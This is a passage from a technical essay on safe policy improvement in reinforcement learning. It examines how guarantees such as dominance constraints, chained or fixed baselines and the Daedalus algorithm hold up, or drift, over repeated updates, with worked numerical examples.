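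The estimation error may also change from round to round. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) keeps a running total, adding the current round's error to γ times the previous total. With γ = 0.9, an error from 20 rounds ago counts for about 12% as much as a new one, so poor early estimates do little lasting damage. *Finite-difference neural policy iteration for high-dimensional degenerate Hamilton–Jacobi equations* (Yang and Kim, 2026) proves a similar result for systems that change continuously over time. In its bound, old errors can fade at any chosen rate, but a faster rate multiplies all the errors by a much larger factor. The proof also needs some random noise in every direction of movement, which the method adds where the system has none.

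### Small steps with a guaranteed gain

A greedy step changes the action in every state at once, using the old policy's values. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proposed a more gradual update called conservative policy iteration. Each time the agent acts, it follows the greedy policy with a small probability α and the current policy otherwise.

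Whether this helps depends on the advantage of the greedy policy's actions, meaning how much better they are than the current policy's usual choice in the same state. Let A be the average advantage over the states that the current policy visits, and let M be the largest advantage or disadvantage in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that

gain in value ≥ [ α / (1 − γ) ] · [ A − 2αγM / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

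The term with A is the expected gain if the agent kept visiting the same states. The other term is a penalty for visiting different ones. Until the agent first follows the greedy policy, it visits the same states as before. After that, it may reach states where the greedy policy's actions are bad, but it does harm there only if it follows the greedy policy again. For small α, the expected gain is therefore proportional to α and the penalty to α², so a small enough step makes the bound positive whenever A is positive.

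Suppose γ is 0.9, A is 0.02 and M is 0.1. The bound is −1.6 for a full greedy step (α = 1) and −0.07 for α = 0.1. It is positive for α below about 0.012 and peaks near α = 0.006, where it guarantees a gain of about 0.0006 on a scale of 0 to 10. A full step might well do better, but the bound cannot rule out a large loss.

The complete algorithm also has to estimate A, and it stops when the estimate is too low to conclude with confidence that A is positive. Kakade and Langford rescale values to lie between 0 and the maximum reward. If that maximum is 1 and the owners choose a precision of 0.1, every update raises the value by at least 0.1² / 72, or about 0.00014, so there can be at most 7,200 updates before the value would exceed 1. Because the owners know this limit in advance, they can account for repeated testing by dividing a total error rate of 5% among all 7,200 updates. Each estimate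 then needs only about 3.4 times as much data as a single estimate with a 5% error rate, since the data required grows with the logarithm of the number of updates.

This guarantee prevents drift differently from the long-run limit of approximate policy iteration, because with 95% probability every update is an improvement and there are no losses to undo. But the improvement is in the average value over starting states that the owners choose, usually a broad mix, and the algorithm must be able to restart the agent in them. Kakade and Langford point out that an update cannot always improve both this average and the value from the real starting states. A customer-service agent could get better on a broad mix of test requests but worse on the requests customers actually send.

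*Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) developed the idea further with an algorithm that looks, at each round, for the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement over the current one. The later journal version explains that small changes make such a guarantee possible because similar policies visit similar states, so value estimates for the old policy remain informative about the new one.

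### What practical versions give up

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, brought this reasoning to neural networks. Its theory also starts with the predicted gain and subtracts a penalty for the distance between the new policy and the old one. The practical algorithm instead limits that distance at each update. TRPO's popular successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion.

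The original guarantees do not fully hold for these algorithms. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory requires accurate values for essentially every combination of state and action. A neural network that generalizes from limited experience does not provide them, so the policy may oscillate or settle at poor performance even though each step is small.

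Eshwar and colleagues propose protecting a lower bound on the value instead of the value itself. Their algorithm, Reliable Policy Iteration, accepts a new set of estimates only if no estimate is lower than before and none exceeds the value computed by looking one step ahead. They prove that such estimates never exceed the true values. If the estimate for some state is 7.0 and the true value is 7.6, the next policy may lower the true value to 7.2 but never below 7.0, and the estimate itself can't fall. The guarantee holds for any type of value estimator, provided that the first estimates meet the one-step condition and the algorithm can check it for every state and action. With a crude estimator, however, the estimates may stay far below the optimal values. In experiments with simulated robots, where the algorithm could not check every state, the estimates often rose steadily and often stayed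 below the measured returns, but not always.

Deep SPI has one guarantee for ideal conditions and another for learned models. It keeps each update within a neighbourhood of the current policy, where an action's new probability must be between 2 − C and C times its old one, for a number C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action with probability 0.5 can move to between 0.4 and 0.6. The policy can still move far from the original over many updates. For example, an action that starts at 1% could reach 38% after 20 updates. For ideal conditions, Delgrange and colleagues prove that the policy's value never falls and eventually reaches the optimum. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a first policy that gives every action some probability, data that cover every state, and exact advantages.

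When the agent relies on a learned model of its environment, the real gain may be smaller than the predicted gain by up to

ζ = L · e · [ 1 / (1/D − γ) + 1 / (1 − γ) ]

L is the average length of a run, e combines the model's errors about rewards and transitions, and D is the largest factor by which any action's probability rises. The result assumes that runs end, the model is sufficiently smooth, the discount factor γ is above 0.5, D is below 1/γ, and the agent's way of representing states stays fixed during the update.

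With γ = 0.9, L = 10 and e = 0.001, ζ is 0.29 for D = 1.05 and 1.2 for D = 1.10. Smaller changes lower ζ, but never below 0.20, because this bound, like SPIBB's, allows for errors in evaluating both policies. Twenty updates with D = 1.05 that each look neutral in the model could therefore lose up to 5.8 in total.

Like PPO, the version of Deep SPI that Delgrange and colleagues tested removes the incentive to leave the neighbourhood but does not strictly prevent this. Across 57 Atari games with added randomness, it scored better overall than PPO and another model-learning method. A variant that learned its policy entirely from imagined runs had a lower median score than both of those methods. These scores cover whole training runs, so they do not show how often a single update made the policy worse.

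Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) apply the small-step idea to return and safety together in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. When the change that raises the return conflicts with the one that lowers risk, their method removes the opposing parts of both and combines the rest. With a small enough step, every such update improves both measures. The proof assumes exact knowledge of how each measure responds to a change in the policy, but a real learner has to estimate this from data.

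### Allowances that depend on the change or the remaining budget

A policy can also affect the people around it. If a self-driving car becomes more assertive, pedestrians may react differently, and data collected under the old policy no longer describe them. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Their car keeps clear of a zone around each pedestrian's predicted path. The required radius for the next policy is

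new radius = measured radius + β × size of the policy change

The measured radius comes from fresh runs of the current policy and is wide enough to contain about 90% of the pedestrians' actual paths. β is an upper limit on how strongly pedestrians can react to a change in the car's behaviour. A smaller change needs a smaller allowance, and the allowance is zero if the car's behaviour stays the same.

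These allowances do not add up, because the algorithm measures the radius again after every update. Each new plan must also avoid collisions in at least 90% of runs, regardless of how the previous plan performed. The guarantee for each update holds with a chosen probability over the measurement data, which was 95% in the experiments. It assumes a safe starting radius, a valid β and a plan that can satisfy the wider safety zone.

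Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also show when the radius settles near its ideal value. A new radius changes the car's plan, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour and so the radius the car needs. Let κ measure the strength of this feedback. If κ is below 1/3, each update multiplies the influence of old measurement errors by 2κ / (1 − κ). With κ = 0.2 this factor is 0.5, so their influence halves with each update. If every measurement error is at most ε, the radius eventually stays within ε / (1 − 3κ) of its ideal value, or 2.5ε for κ = 0.2. But the result needs all the measurements to succeed, so their failure probabilities still add up, as in the union bound.

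In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the method kept coverage at its 90% target while the radius shrank. A version without the allowance for policy changes had almost no coverage in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilized. A second simulation used six drones and κ = 0.6, which is outside the range where the theory guarantees convergence. The radius still fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and about 1.02 after five. This test is weak evidence about safety, since every method, including those without valid guarantees, avoided collisions in all runs, and the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

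One algorithm in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) controls the total more directly. It is also called safe policy iteration, but it keeps an expected total, such as damage to a robot, within a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 units of damage and the current policy's expected damage is 7. The next policy can add at most 3, which the algorithm can spread evenly over the expected length of a run, at 0.15 per step if a run lasts 20 steps. If the new policy's expected damage is 9, the following update can add at most 1. The algorithm needs a first policy that respects the limit, and its exact version needs a known model of the environment. Under those conditions, the expected damage stays at or below 10 after any number of updates.

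## What changes when each policy must stochastically dominate the last?

Most of the guarantees so far protect an average, which can stay the same while disasters become much more common. Suppose the customer-service agent sometimes causes a disaster, such as deleting the customer's account. A success still earns 1 and an ordinary failure, which leaves the request unresolved, still earns 0, but a disaster earns −2. The original policy succeeds in 80% of runs, has ordinary failures in 19.5% and causes a disaster in 0.5%, so its value is now 0.79. A policy that succeeds in 93% of runs and causes a disaster in the other 7% has the same value, so a test of averages gives no reason to reject it, although disasters are 14 times as likely.

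First-order stochastic dominance compares whole distributions of returns. One distribution dominates another if its returns are no more likely than the other's to fall below any given threshold. This agent has only three possible returns, so the owners need to compare only the chance of a disaster and the chance of anything short of a success.

| Policy | Disaster | Ordinary failure | Success | Anything short of a success | Value |
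|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 19.5% | 80% | 20% | 0.79 |
| Candidate A | 0.5% | 17.5% | 82% | 18% | 0.81 |
| Candidate B | 1.5% | 10.5% | 88% | 12% | 0.85 |

Candidate A dominates the original. Candidate B has a higher value than A, but neither B nor the original dominates the other. B succeeds more often than the original but also causes more disasters.

*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2006) explains that a dominating distribution is at least as good for everyone who prefers higher returns to lower ones, however they weigh the outcomes. The case for B depends on those weights. If a disaster counted as −10 instead of −2, B's value would be 0.73, below the original's 0.75, but A would still be better than the original.

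### Exact dominance holds for the whole chain

Let Fₖ(t) be the probability that the return of policy k falls below the threshold t. If every accepted policy dominates its predecessor, then for every t

Fₖ(t) ≤ Fₖ₋₁(t) ≤ … ≤ F₁(t) ≤ F₀(t)

Dominance is transitive, so if each policy dominates the one before it, the last policy dominates the original. After 20 or 2,000 updates, the agent still causes disasters in at most 0.5% of runs and succeeds in at least 80%. A chained baseline with zero tolerance also keeps the average from falling below the original's, but dominance keeps the probability of scoring above any threshold from falling as well.

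The drawback is that the owners must reject many attractive candidates, including B. The requirements also become stricter over time. Once the owners accept a policy with 0.1% disasters, no later policy may cause more than that, although they were originally content with 0.5%.

Dominance does not protect individual customers. If the original policy fails 20% of requests, a new policy might fail a completely different 20% and still have the same distribution of returns. It would then pass, because its return would fall below each threshold exactly as often as the original's.

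### Small violations add up

Owners who find exact dominance too strict might let each update raise the probability of falling below any threshold by up to 0.01. The chain of inequalities then becomes

Fₖ(t) ≤ F₀(t) + 0.01·k

After 20 updates, the probability of a disaster can reach 0.005 + 0.20 = 0.205 if every update turns 1% of all runs from successes into disasters. The success rate would also fall from 80% to 60%. Even the first update can triple the risk of a disaster, because the allowance of 0.01 is twice the original probability of one, though it is small compared with the original failure rate of 20%.

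Müller and Wiesel (2026) point out in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* that a fixed allowance in probability does not define an order. Policy 1 can be within the allowance of the original policy, and policy 2 within the allowance of policy 1, while policy 2 is outside the allowance of the original.

A proportional allowance protects rare outcomes better. If each update is allowed to raise every such probability by 5% of its current level, the disaster probability can grow only from 0.005 to 0.013 in 20 updates. The probability of falling short of a success, however, can grow from 0.20 to 0.53. The bigger problem is measuring such small changes. The first update is allowed to raise the disaster probability by only 0.00025, and a test that can detect that increase needs about 430,000 runs of each policy. Even then, a candidate exactly as safe as the baseline would pass only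 half the time.

Unlike either allowance, a measure called the violation area takes account of how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose the owners sort 1,000 typical runs of each policy from worst to best and compare them rank by rank. The original has 5 disasters, 195 ordinary failures and 800 successes, while candidate B has 15 disasters, 105 ordinary failures and 880 successes. At ranks 6 to 15, B has a disaster where the original has an ordinary failure, a loss of 2 at each rank. At ranks 121 to 200, B has a success where the original has a failure, a gain of 1 at each rank. Averaged over all 1,000 ranks, the losses come to 0.02, which is the violation area, and the gains come to 0.08. The difference, 0.06, is the change in value.

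In mathematical terms, the return at a given rank is a quantile. If Q(q) is the return at the point where a share q of the sorted runs lies below it, then

violation area = ∫ max(0, Q_old(q) − Q_new(q)) dq, for q from 0 to 1

At any rank, the loss over two updates is at most the loss in the first plus the loss in the second. Adding up over all ranks shows that the violation area relative to the original policy is at most the sum of the areas for the individual updates. Müller and Wiesel prove a more general version that also covers outcomes with several measures.

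An allowance of 0.02 per update therefore permits a total violation area of 0.40 after 20 updates, just as tolerances on the average add up. This allowance is stricter than a tolerance of 0.02 on the average, because gains elsewhere cannot make up for losses. A disaster scores 2 lower than an ordinary failure, so each update can raise the disaster probability by at most 0.01, and 20 updates can raise it to about 0.20. If a disaster counted as −20, the same allowance would permit a rise of only 0.001 per update, and the probability could reach 0.025 after 20.

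### A relative tolerance survives chaining

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, proposed a tolerance that depends on the size of the gains. Their example is a gamble that pays a million dollars with 99% probability and nothing otherwise. Almost everyone would choose it over a guaranteed dollar, but it does not dominate the dollar because it has a 1% chance of paying less.

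Their rule, almost stochastic dominance, limits the violation area to a fixed fraction ε of the total area between the two distributions (losses plus gains). In the million-dollar example, the violation is about one hundred-millionth of the total. For candidate B, it is 0.02 out of 0.10, or 20%, so B passes if ε is at least 0.2.

The fraction must be below one half, so that the losses are smaller than the gains and the new policy has a higher average unless the two distributions are identical. At exactly one half, the rule would compare only averages.

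The same fraction holds for a whole chain, as a short calculation shows. Let L be the violation area of an update and M its gain in value. The gains by rank add up to L + M, so the total area is 2L + M. The rule L ≤ ε(2L + M) is then equivalent to

L ≤ [ ε / (1 − 2ε) ] · M

Over several updates, the overall violation is at most the sum of the violation areas from each update, and the overall gain in value is exactly the sum of the individual gains. The inequality therefore holds between the original and the last policy with the same ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, the overall violation is at most a third of the overall gain in value.

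Leshno and Levy's interpretation in terms of preferences leads to the same result. They prove that a policy passes exactly when everyone in a certain group finds it at least as good as the policy it is tested against. For people in this group, an extra unit of return matters at most 1/ε − 1 times as much at one level of return as at another, or four times for ε = 0.2. If they all find policy 1 at least as good as the original and policy 2 at least as good as policy 1, they all find policy 2 at least as good as the original.

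The choice of ε thus determines whose preferences count. Someone who weights each unit of the step from failure to disaster more than four times as heavily as each unit of the step from failure to success would reject B. Leshno and Levy treat ε as a subjective choice and suggest experiments to find a level at which, say, 95% of people agree with the ranking.

The absolute violation can still grow. Suppose the owners accept B and then a second update that makes the same changes again, leaving the agent with 2.5% disasters, 1.5% ordinary failures and 96% successes. The violation relative to the original is 0.04 out of a total of 0.20, which is still 20%, but disasters are five times as common as at the start. In this example, the disaster rate can rise to at most 2.7%, however many updates follow, because the agent runs out of failures to turn into successes. If returns have no upper limit,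 the absolute violation can grow without limit. A total gain in value of 100 would allow a violation area of up to 33.

The relative rule also prevents the kind of bio-creep that Feng and colleagues simulated, in which each update lost more on one measure of accuracy than it gained on the other. Müller and Wiesel's version of the rule adds up the losses and gains across measures, so it would reject all these updates.

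However, the result depends on how the rule measures violations. Some methods square the difference at each rank before adding. Müller and Wiesel give an example with returns of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, each with a probability of 20%. The first update lowers the return from 10 to 9 in 1% of runs and raises it from 50 to 51 in another 10%. The squared violation is one eleventh of the total squared change. The second update lowers the same 1% of runs from 9 to 8 and raises a different 10% from 40 to 41, which again gives one eleventh. Measured from the start, the two updates together give one sixth. With a limit of one tenth, each update therefore passes but their combination fails.

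This happens because two losses of 1 in the same run become a squared loss of 4, while gains in different runs simply add. After nine such updates, the fraction would be 47%. With unsquared differences, it would stay at one eleventh.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the squared fraction to compare language models. It notes that a single threshold is hard to choose when many models need a consistent ranking, so it ranks each model by its average result against all the others. That may work well for a fixed set of models, but a team that accepted updates whenever the squared fraction was within a limit would have no guarantee against drift.

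Owners can also estimate the fraction for each update instead of testing it against a fixed limit. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) focuses on the smallest ε for which one distribution almost dominates another. The largest fraction in a chain of updates, rather than the sum, sets the limit for the whole chain, so if the true fractions are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08, the last policy almost dominates the original with ε = 0.12.

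### How much slack the data force

No finite sample can establish exact dominance, so owners who want it may still have to accept some slack. Suppose returns vary continuously and a candidate has the same distribution as the baseline. With 10,000 runs of each, the chance that the candidate looks at least as good at every threshold is 1 in 10,001. Owners who required this result would reject nearly every candidate that only matches the baseline.

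The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality shows how much slack they need if they want to cover all thresholds at once. In the form that *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) presents, the observed share of runs below a threshold differs from the true probability by at most

Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

at every threshold simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of runs. For 10,000 runs and δ = 0.025, Δ is 0.0148. Two policies together then have an uncertainty of about 0.03, with a confidence of at least 95%.

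So even if a candidate's observed distribution exactly matches the baseline's, the owners can conclude only that the candidate is at most 0.03 more likely to fall below any given threshold. After 20 such updates, the guaranteed limit on the disaster probability would be about 0.60. Reducing the margin from 0.03 to 0.01 would take about 88,000 runs of each policy. As with tests of averages, the risk that at least one of the 20 conclusions is wrong also adds up.

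In *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, Wei and Dudley (2011) prove a bound for the difference between two samples from the same distribution. For two samples of 10,000, there is at most a 5% chance that the observed shares differ by more than 0.019 at one or more thresholds. A larger difference is therefore evidence that the policies differ, but a smaller one does not show that the candidate is safe, just as "no significant harm found" does not show non-inferiority.

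The uncertainty is much smaller for a rare event at a single threshold chosen in advance. If disasters occur in 0.5% of runs, 10,000 runs of each policy measure the difference in disaster rates to within about 0.0016, with 95% one-sided confidence. Owners could allow an increase of 0.002 per update, and a candidate as safe as the baseline would pass about 64% of the time. Twenty updates could still raise the disaster probability from 0.005 to 0.045, but that is far below 0.60. For a whole range of thresholds, *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) derives bounds that narrow where the probability of falling below the threshold is close to 0 or 1.

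Even these improvements cannot help far enough into the tail. Davidson and Duclos consider a test whose null hypothesis is that the new policy does not dominate. To reject it, the new policy must do significantly better at every threshold. The evidence is typically weakest at the worst run in the combined data. Even if the old policy produced that run, the comparison there is one bad run against none, so the test statistic is about 1 whatever the sample size, while significance at the 5% level requires 1.645. The test can therefore never establish dominance over the full range of a continuous distribution.

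Their solution is to test dominance only within a limited range of thresholds. The range can begin where the data contain enough bad runs. Suppose the old policy produced five runs below some threshold and the new policy none. If the two policies were equally risky, this would happen by luck with a probability of 1 in 32, which is low enough for a 5% test at that threshold. Below it, the owners can at best show that very bad runs are rare, not how bad they are.

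In simulations of the hardest case, where two distributions touch at one point and dominance holds everywhere else, Davidson and Duclos's 5% test wrongly found dominance in about 1% of trials with samples of 64 and 43, and in 4.4% with samples of 4,096 and 3,067. The test was very conservative with the small samples, and they found that resampling methods brought the error rate much closer to 5%.

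More data cannot remove the problem, because exact dominance is fragile. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) explains that small variations in the tails can create or destroy it. Müller and Wiesel cite a proof that whenever one distribution dominates another that is bounded, an arbitrarily small change can end the dominance.

Almost stochastic dominance is more robust if the gain is large compared with the error in the data. Candidate B's losses are 25% of its gains, and its value is 0.06 higher than the original's. If the estimate of B's distribution is wrong by an average of 0.006 per rank, Müller and Wiesel's bound limits the true losses to 32.5% of the gains, or ε = 0.245 instead of 0.2. These errors do not accumulate over a chain, because only the worst update matters. But if B's value were only 0.006 higher, the same error would mean that the true losses could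 be as large as the gains, so the rule is hard to apply to small improvements.

### Learning methods with a dominance constraint

In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) use a chained baseline inside a learning algorithm. At each round, the algorithm searches for a policy that beats the current one by more than ε at every threshold in a chosen interval. If no such policy exists, the current one counts as approximately optimal.

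First-order dominance requires a margin of improvement instead of allowing slack. For every threshold in the interval, each round must lower the probability of falling below that threshold by more than ε. With ε = 0.01 and an original failure rate of 20%, fewer than 20 rounds are possible. The interval could not include the threshold for disasters, because their probability of 0.005 cannot fall by 0.01.

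Cen and colleagues object to a fixed reference because two policies may both dominate it and have the same average even though one dominates the other. An algorithm that maximizes the average could then choose the worse one. The objection applies to second-order dominance, which compares the average shortfall below each threshold. Under first-order dominance, a stronger condition that compares the probability of a shortfall, the dominating policy has the higher average whenever the distributions differ, so the algorithm would not choose the worse one.

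Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, use a fixed reference distribution. They maximize the long-run average reward among policies whose rewards dominate that distribution in the second-order sense, and show how to find the best such policy by linear programming. Like Davidson and Duclos, they restrict the comparison to a bounded interval, in their case because an unbounded range would cause major technical difficulties.

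### RAD rewards gains but does not limit losses

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, scores an answer's helpfulness and harmfulness separately and limits the average harm score, or cost. RAD instead constrains the whole distribution of costs.

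The training has three stages:

1. Chittepu and colleagues fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on examples of good answers. The result is the reference model, which stays fixed from then on.
2. They train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm on a dataset of human comparisons.
3. They train the policy to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model and a constraint on its costs.

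The constraint compares the two models' costs rank by rank:

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ, for q from 0 to 1

Lower costs are better, so the left side adds up the cost reductions at all ranks. Chittepu and colleagues set κ to 10. During training, they estimate the ranked costs from sampled answers, smooth the comparison so they can compute how it responds to changes in the model, and adjust the weight of the constraint.

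They also tested versions that weight some ranks more than others. One counts only the worst 10% of answers, another focuses on a single rank near the 90th percentile, and four use weights that rise gradually towards the worst answers. For comparison, they trained a Safe RLHF model with an average cost limit of −10, which requires about the same average improvement because the reference model's average cost was close to zero.

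The table gives averages over three training runs. The cost model scored safety on prompts from the same dataset. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared answers to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Answers rated safe | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 12% | 68% |
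| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, one rank near the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, worst 10% only | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, gradually rising weights (four versions) | 94–96% | 25–34% | 20–29% |

All versions of RAD were much safer than the reference model. Their advantage over Safe RLHF was smaller and came from putting extra weight on the worst answers. The version with equal weights, which is closest to plain dominance, did no better than Safe RLHF's limit on the average. Results also varied between training runs, and the safety of the single-rank version varied by about 10 percentage points. Four versions, including the one with equal weights, were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, as scored by the reward model, and the other three were less helpful.

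A model can satisfy the constraint without achieving dominance, which Chittepu and colleagues say the constraint encourages, because it counts only the ranks where costs fall. Suppose a new model's costs are 14 lower in 90% of the distribution and 20 higher in the worst 10%. The reductions come to 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, which is above the required 10, so the model satisfies the constraint even though its most harmful answers have become worse. It would still do so if costs in the worst 10% were 1,000 higher, which would raise the average cost by about 87.

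Chittepu and colleagues account for this problem by proving that the weighted average cost falls by at least κ minus the weighted cost increases. A reduction of the full κ is therefore guaranteed only if costs do not rise at any rank. They write that the increases typically approach zero towards the end of training. Readers cannot confirm this from the reported dominance scores, because each score subtracts the increases from the reductions.

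Even if a test gives extra weight to the worst answers, a model can pass while a smaller group of them gets worse. If only the worst 10% count, the model in the example fails because its costs there have risen. But it would pass if costs were 14 lower in nine-tenths of that group and 20 higher in the rest, which is the worst 1% of all answers. The weighted reductions would again be 12.6.

The experiments cover only one round of training, against the fixed reference. If the owners repeated the procedure, testing each new model against the last, each update could again lower costs by 14 in 90% of the distribution and raise them by 20 in the worst 10%. After 20 updates, costs in the worst 10% would be 400 higher than at the start, even though every update satisfied the constraint.

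A fixed baseline does not solve this. Once a model's costs are 14 lower than the reference model's in 90% of the distribution, each later update can leave those costs unchanged, raise the others by 20, and still meet the requirement. After 20 updates, costs in the worst 10% are again 400 higher, and the average cost is 27 higher than the reference model's. The penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages changes this large but does not prevent them.

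To prevent this, the owners would need a separate limit on the cost increases. A limit of 1 would exclude the first example, where the increases come to 0.1 × 20 = 2. Like any other violation area, these limits add up under a chained baseline, to a total of 20 after 20 updates, whereas the total would stay at 1 under a fixed baseline.

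## Does testing every update against the original policy prevent the drift?

A fixed baseline stops the tolerances from adding up. Every candidate has to reach the same floor, V₀ − ζ, where V₀ is the value of the original policy. The guarantee for the k-th update is

P( Vₖ ≥ V₀ − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

and the tolerance counts once, whatever k is. For the customer-service agent, the floor is 0.78 after one update and still 0.78 after 20 or 2,000. Under the chained rule it would be 0.40 after 20.

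A wrong acceptance also does less lasting damage under the fixed rule. Suppose a policy with a true value of 0.77 passes by luck. The next candidate then has to reach only 0.75 under the chained rule, but still has to reach 0.78 under the fixed rule. The next correct acceptance under the fixed rule therefore brings the true value back to at least 0.78.

### Daedalus

The best-known algorithm of this kind is Daedalus, the repeated version of the 2015 algorithm by Thomas and colleagues. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the original, and repeats three steps:

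1. It collects new runs with the policy on the list that has the highest predicted value.
2. It applies the single-step algorithm, which picks one candidate and tests it against the floor.
3. If the candidate passes and its predicted value is higher than that of every policy on the list, the candidate joins the list and the algorithm empties the test set.

Thomas and colleagues consider the original policy's estimated value a suitable floor for persuading the owners of a working policy to let an algorithm tune it, because the owners are promised performance no lower than they have now.

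The experiments tested a variant, Daedalus2, on three tasks with an error rate of 5%. In the first, an agent had at most ten moves to cross a grid of 16 squares. The second was Mountain Car, and the third used real data from a large company to choose advertisements for website visitors.

| Task | Runs between updates | Trials | Policies wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 100 | none |
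| Mountain Car | 50 | 100 | under 0.6% |
| Advertising | 50 to 500 | 10 | none |

Repeating the update also led to better policies, because a better policy produces more informative data about policies that are better still. With 200 runs of Mountain Car, a single update reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated updates reached between 0.7 and 0.86, depending on the type of confidence bound.

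The low error rates are weaker evidence than they look. Ten trials without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26% per trial. More importantly, the original policies left plenty of room for improvement, so the search probably proposed few candidates below the floor. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a team that has run out of good ideas but keeps submitting candidates.

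### The risk of error still adds up

The union bound of kδ also applies under a fixed baseline, so for 20 rounds at 5% the limit is again 100%. Thomas later corrected the 2015 article's bound of 2δ, which would have given 10%. Thomas's 2015 dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, already had the correct formula.

Using a fixed baseline does not reduce the repeated chances of error, because each test still has its own sampling error.

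The dissertation adds that the 5% guarantee still applies to the last round taken alone. This is of limited use because the policy in use may come from an earlier round. Suppose all 20 candidates have values just under 0.78 and each has a 5% probability of passing an independent test. The last round adds a bad policy only 5% of the time, but after 20 rounds the probability that the agent is running a bad policy is 64%, because there was no good candidate to replace it.

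The fixed rule works better when the supply of candidates is better. Suppose half of them have a value just under 0.78 and half have a value of 0.82. With 1,000 trials per policy, the non-inferiority test passes 5% of the bad ones and 74% of the good ones. Under the fixed rule these rates don't depend on which policy is in use, so in the long run the agent runs a bad policy only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.74), or about 6%, of the time. The chance that a bad policy is accepted at some point still approaches 100%, but a good one usually replaces it soon.

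### Keeping old test data

Daedalus2 keeps the test data that Daedalus discards after each acceptance. If each round produces 50 runs, 40 of them go into the test set, so after 20 rounds Daedalus2 has 800 test runs. Daedalus would have only 40 if it had accepted a policy in the previous round.

The price is a bias that arises as follows:

1. The test data from round 1 determine whether the first candidate passes.
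2. That result determines which policy collects the data in round 2.
3. The round 2 data help to select the second candidate.
4. Daedalus2 tests the second candidate partly on the test data from round 1, which have already influenced its selection.

Reusing old test data is like forming a hypothesis from an experiment and then citing the same experiment as confirmation. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small, since only a yes or no passes from the old test data to the next round. Daedalus2 also uses test data to rank the policies on its list, which adds another slight dependence. The safety test has no such bias before the first change of policy, because the original policy has collected all the data.

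A developer can do real harm by exploiting pass-or-fail test results. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 modifications of a prediction model on the same 100 cases and learned only whether each had passed. Every test compared the modification with the original model and allowed a 10% error rate. The original model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. After each approval, the developer pushed the model further in the same direction.

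In 75% of 400 simulations, at least one inferior modification passed. Much of this is due to the number of tests, since 50 tests on fresh data could also produce many errors. The change in the model's accuracy score, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is more telling. By the end, the tests indicated that the score had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen 0.025 below the original's, even though the original was the baseline throughout.

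Daedalus2 is less exposed to this, because it adds new test runs every round and isn't designed to exploit the test results. But a team of engineers or an automated search is closer to the simulated developer if it sees which candidates passed and proposes similar ones.

### Gains have no protection

The fixed floor does not rise when the agent improves. If the agent's policy has reached a value of 0.95, the fixed rule still allows a policy worth 0.78 to replace it, a loss of 0.17 in one update. The chained rule would require at least 0.93.

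A lower error rate would not prevent such losses, because they don't require an error. A candidate with a value of 0.85 is well above the floor, so if the owners run it 1,000 times, it will almost certainly get the 801 successes it needs, and the agent loses 0.10.

The third step of Daedalus gives some protection, because a candidate must also have a higher predicted value than every policy on the list. But this comparison has no confidence level. If the predictions were as accurate as 1,000 direct trials of each policy, a candidate at 0.85 would almost never outscore a policy at 0.95, but a candidate at 0.94 would do so about 16% of the time. Predictions from reweighted records are usually much noisier. If a worse candidate is chosen, the better policy stays on the list, so the algorithm can return to it when later data favor it.

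Returning to the original level may also be worse than never having left it. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) models a service in which the outcomes of one round's users determine how many users the next round has. If each user brings in at most one user on average, the service almost surely loses all its users eventually. If the average is above one, the service has a chance of growing geometrically. Suppose each resolved request brings in 1.25 users on average and each failure brings in none. Each user then brings in an average of 1.19 users at a success rate of 0.95, but only 0.975 at a success rate of 0.78. An update that the fixed rule permits could therefore turn a growing service into a shrinking one, which would also leave less data for each later test.

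### One estimate of the original for every test

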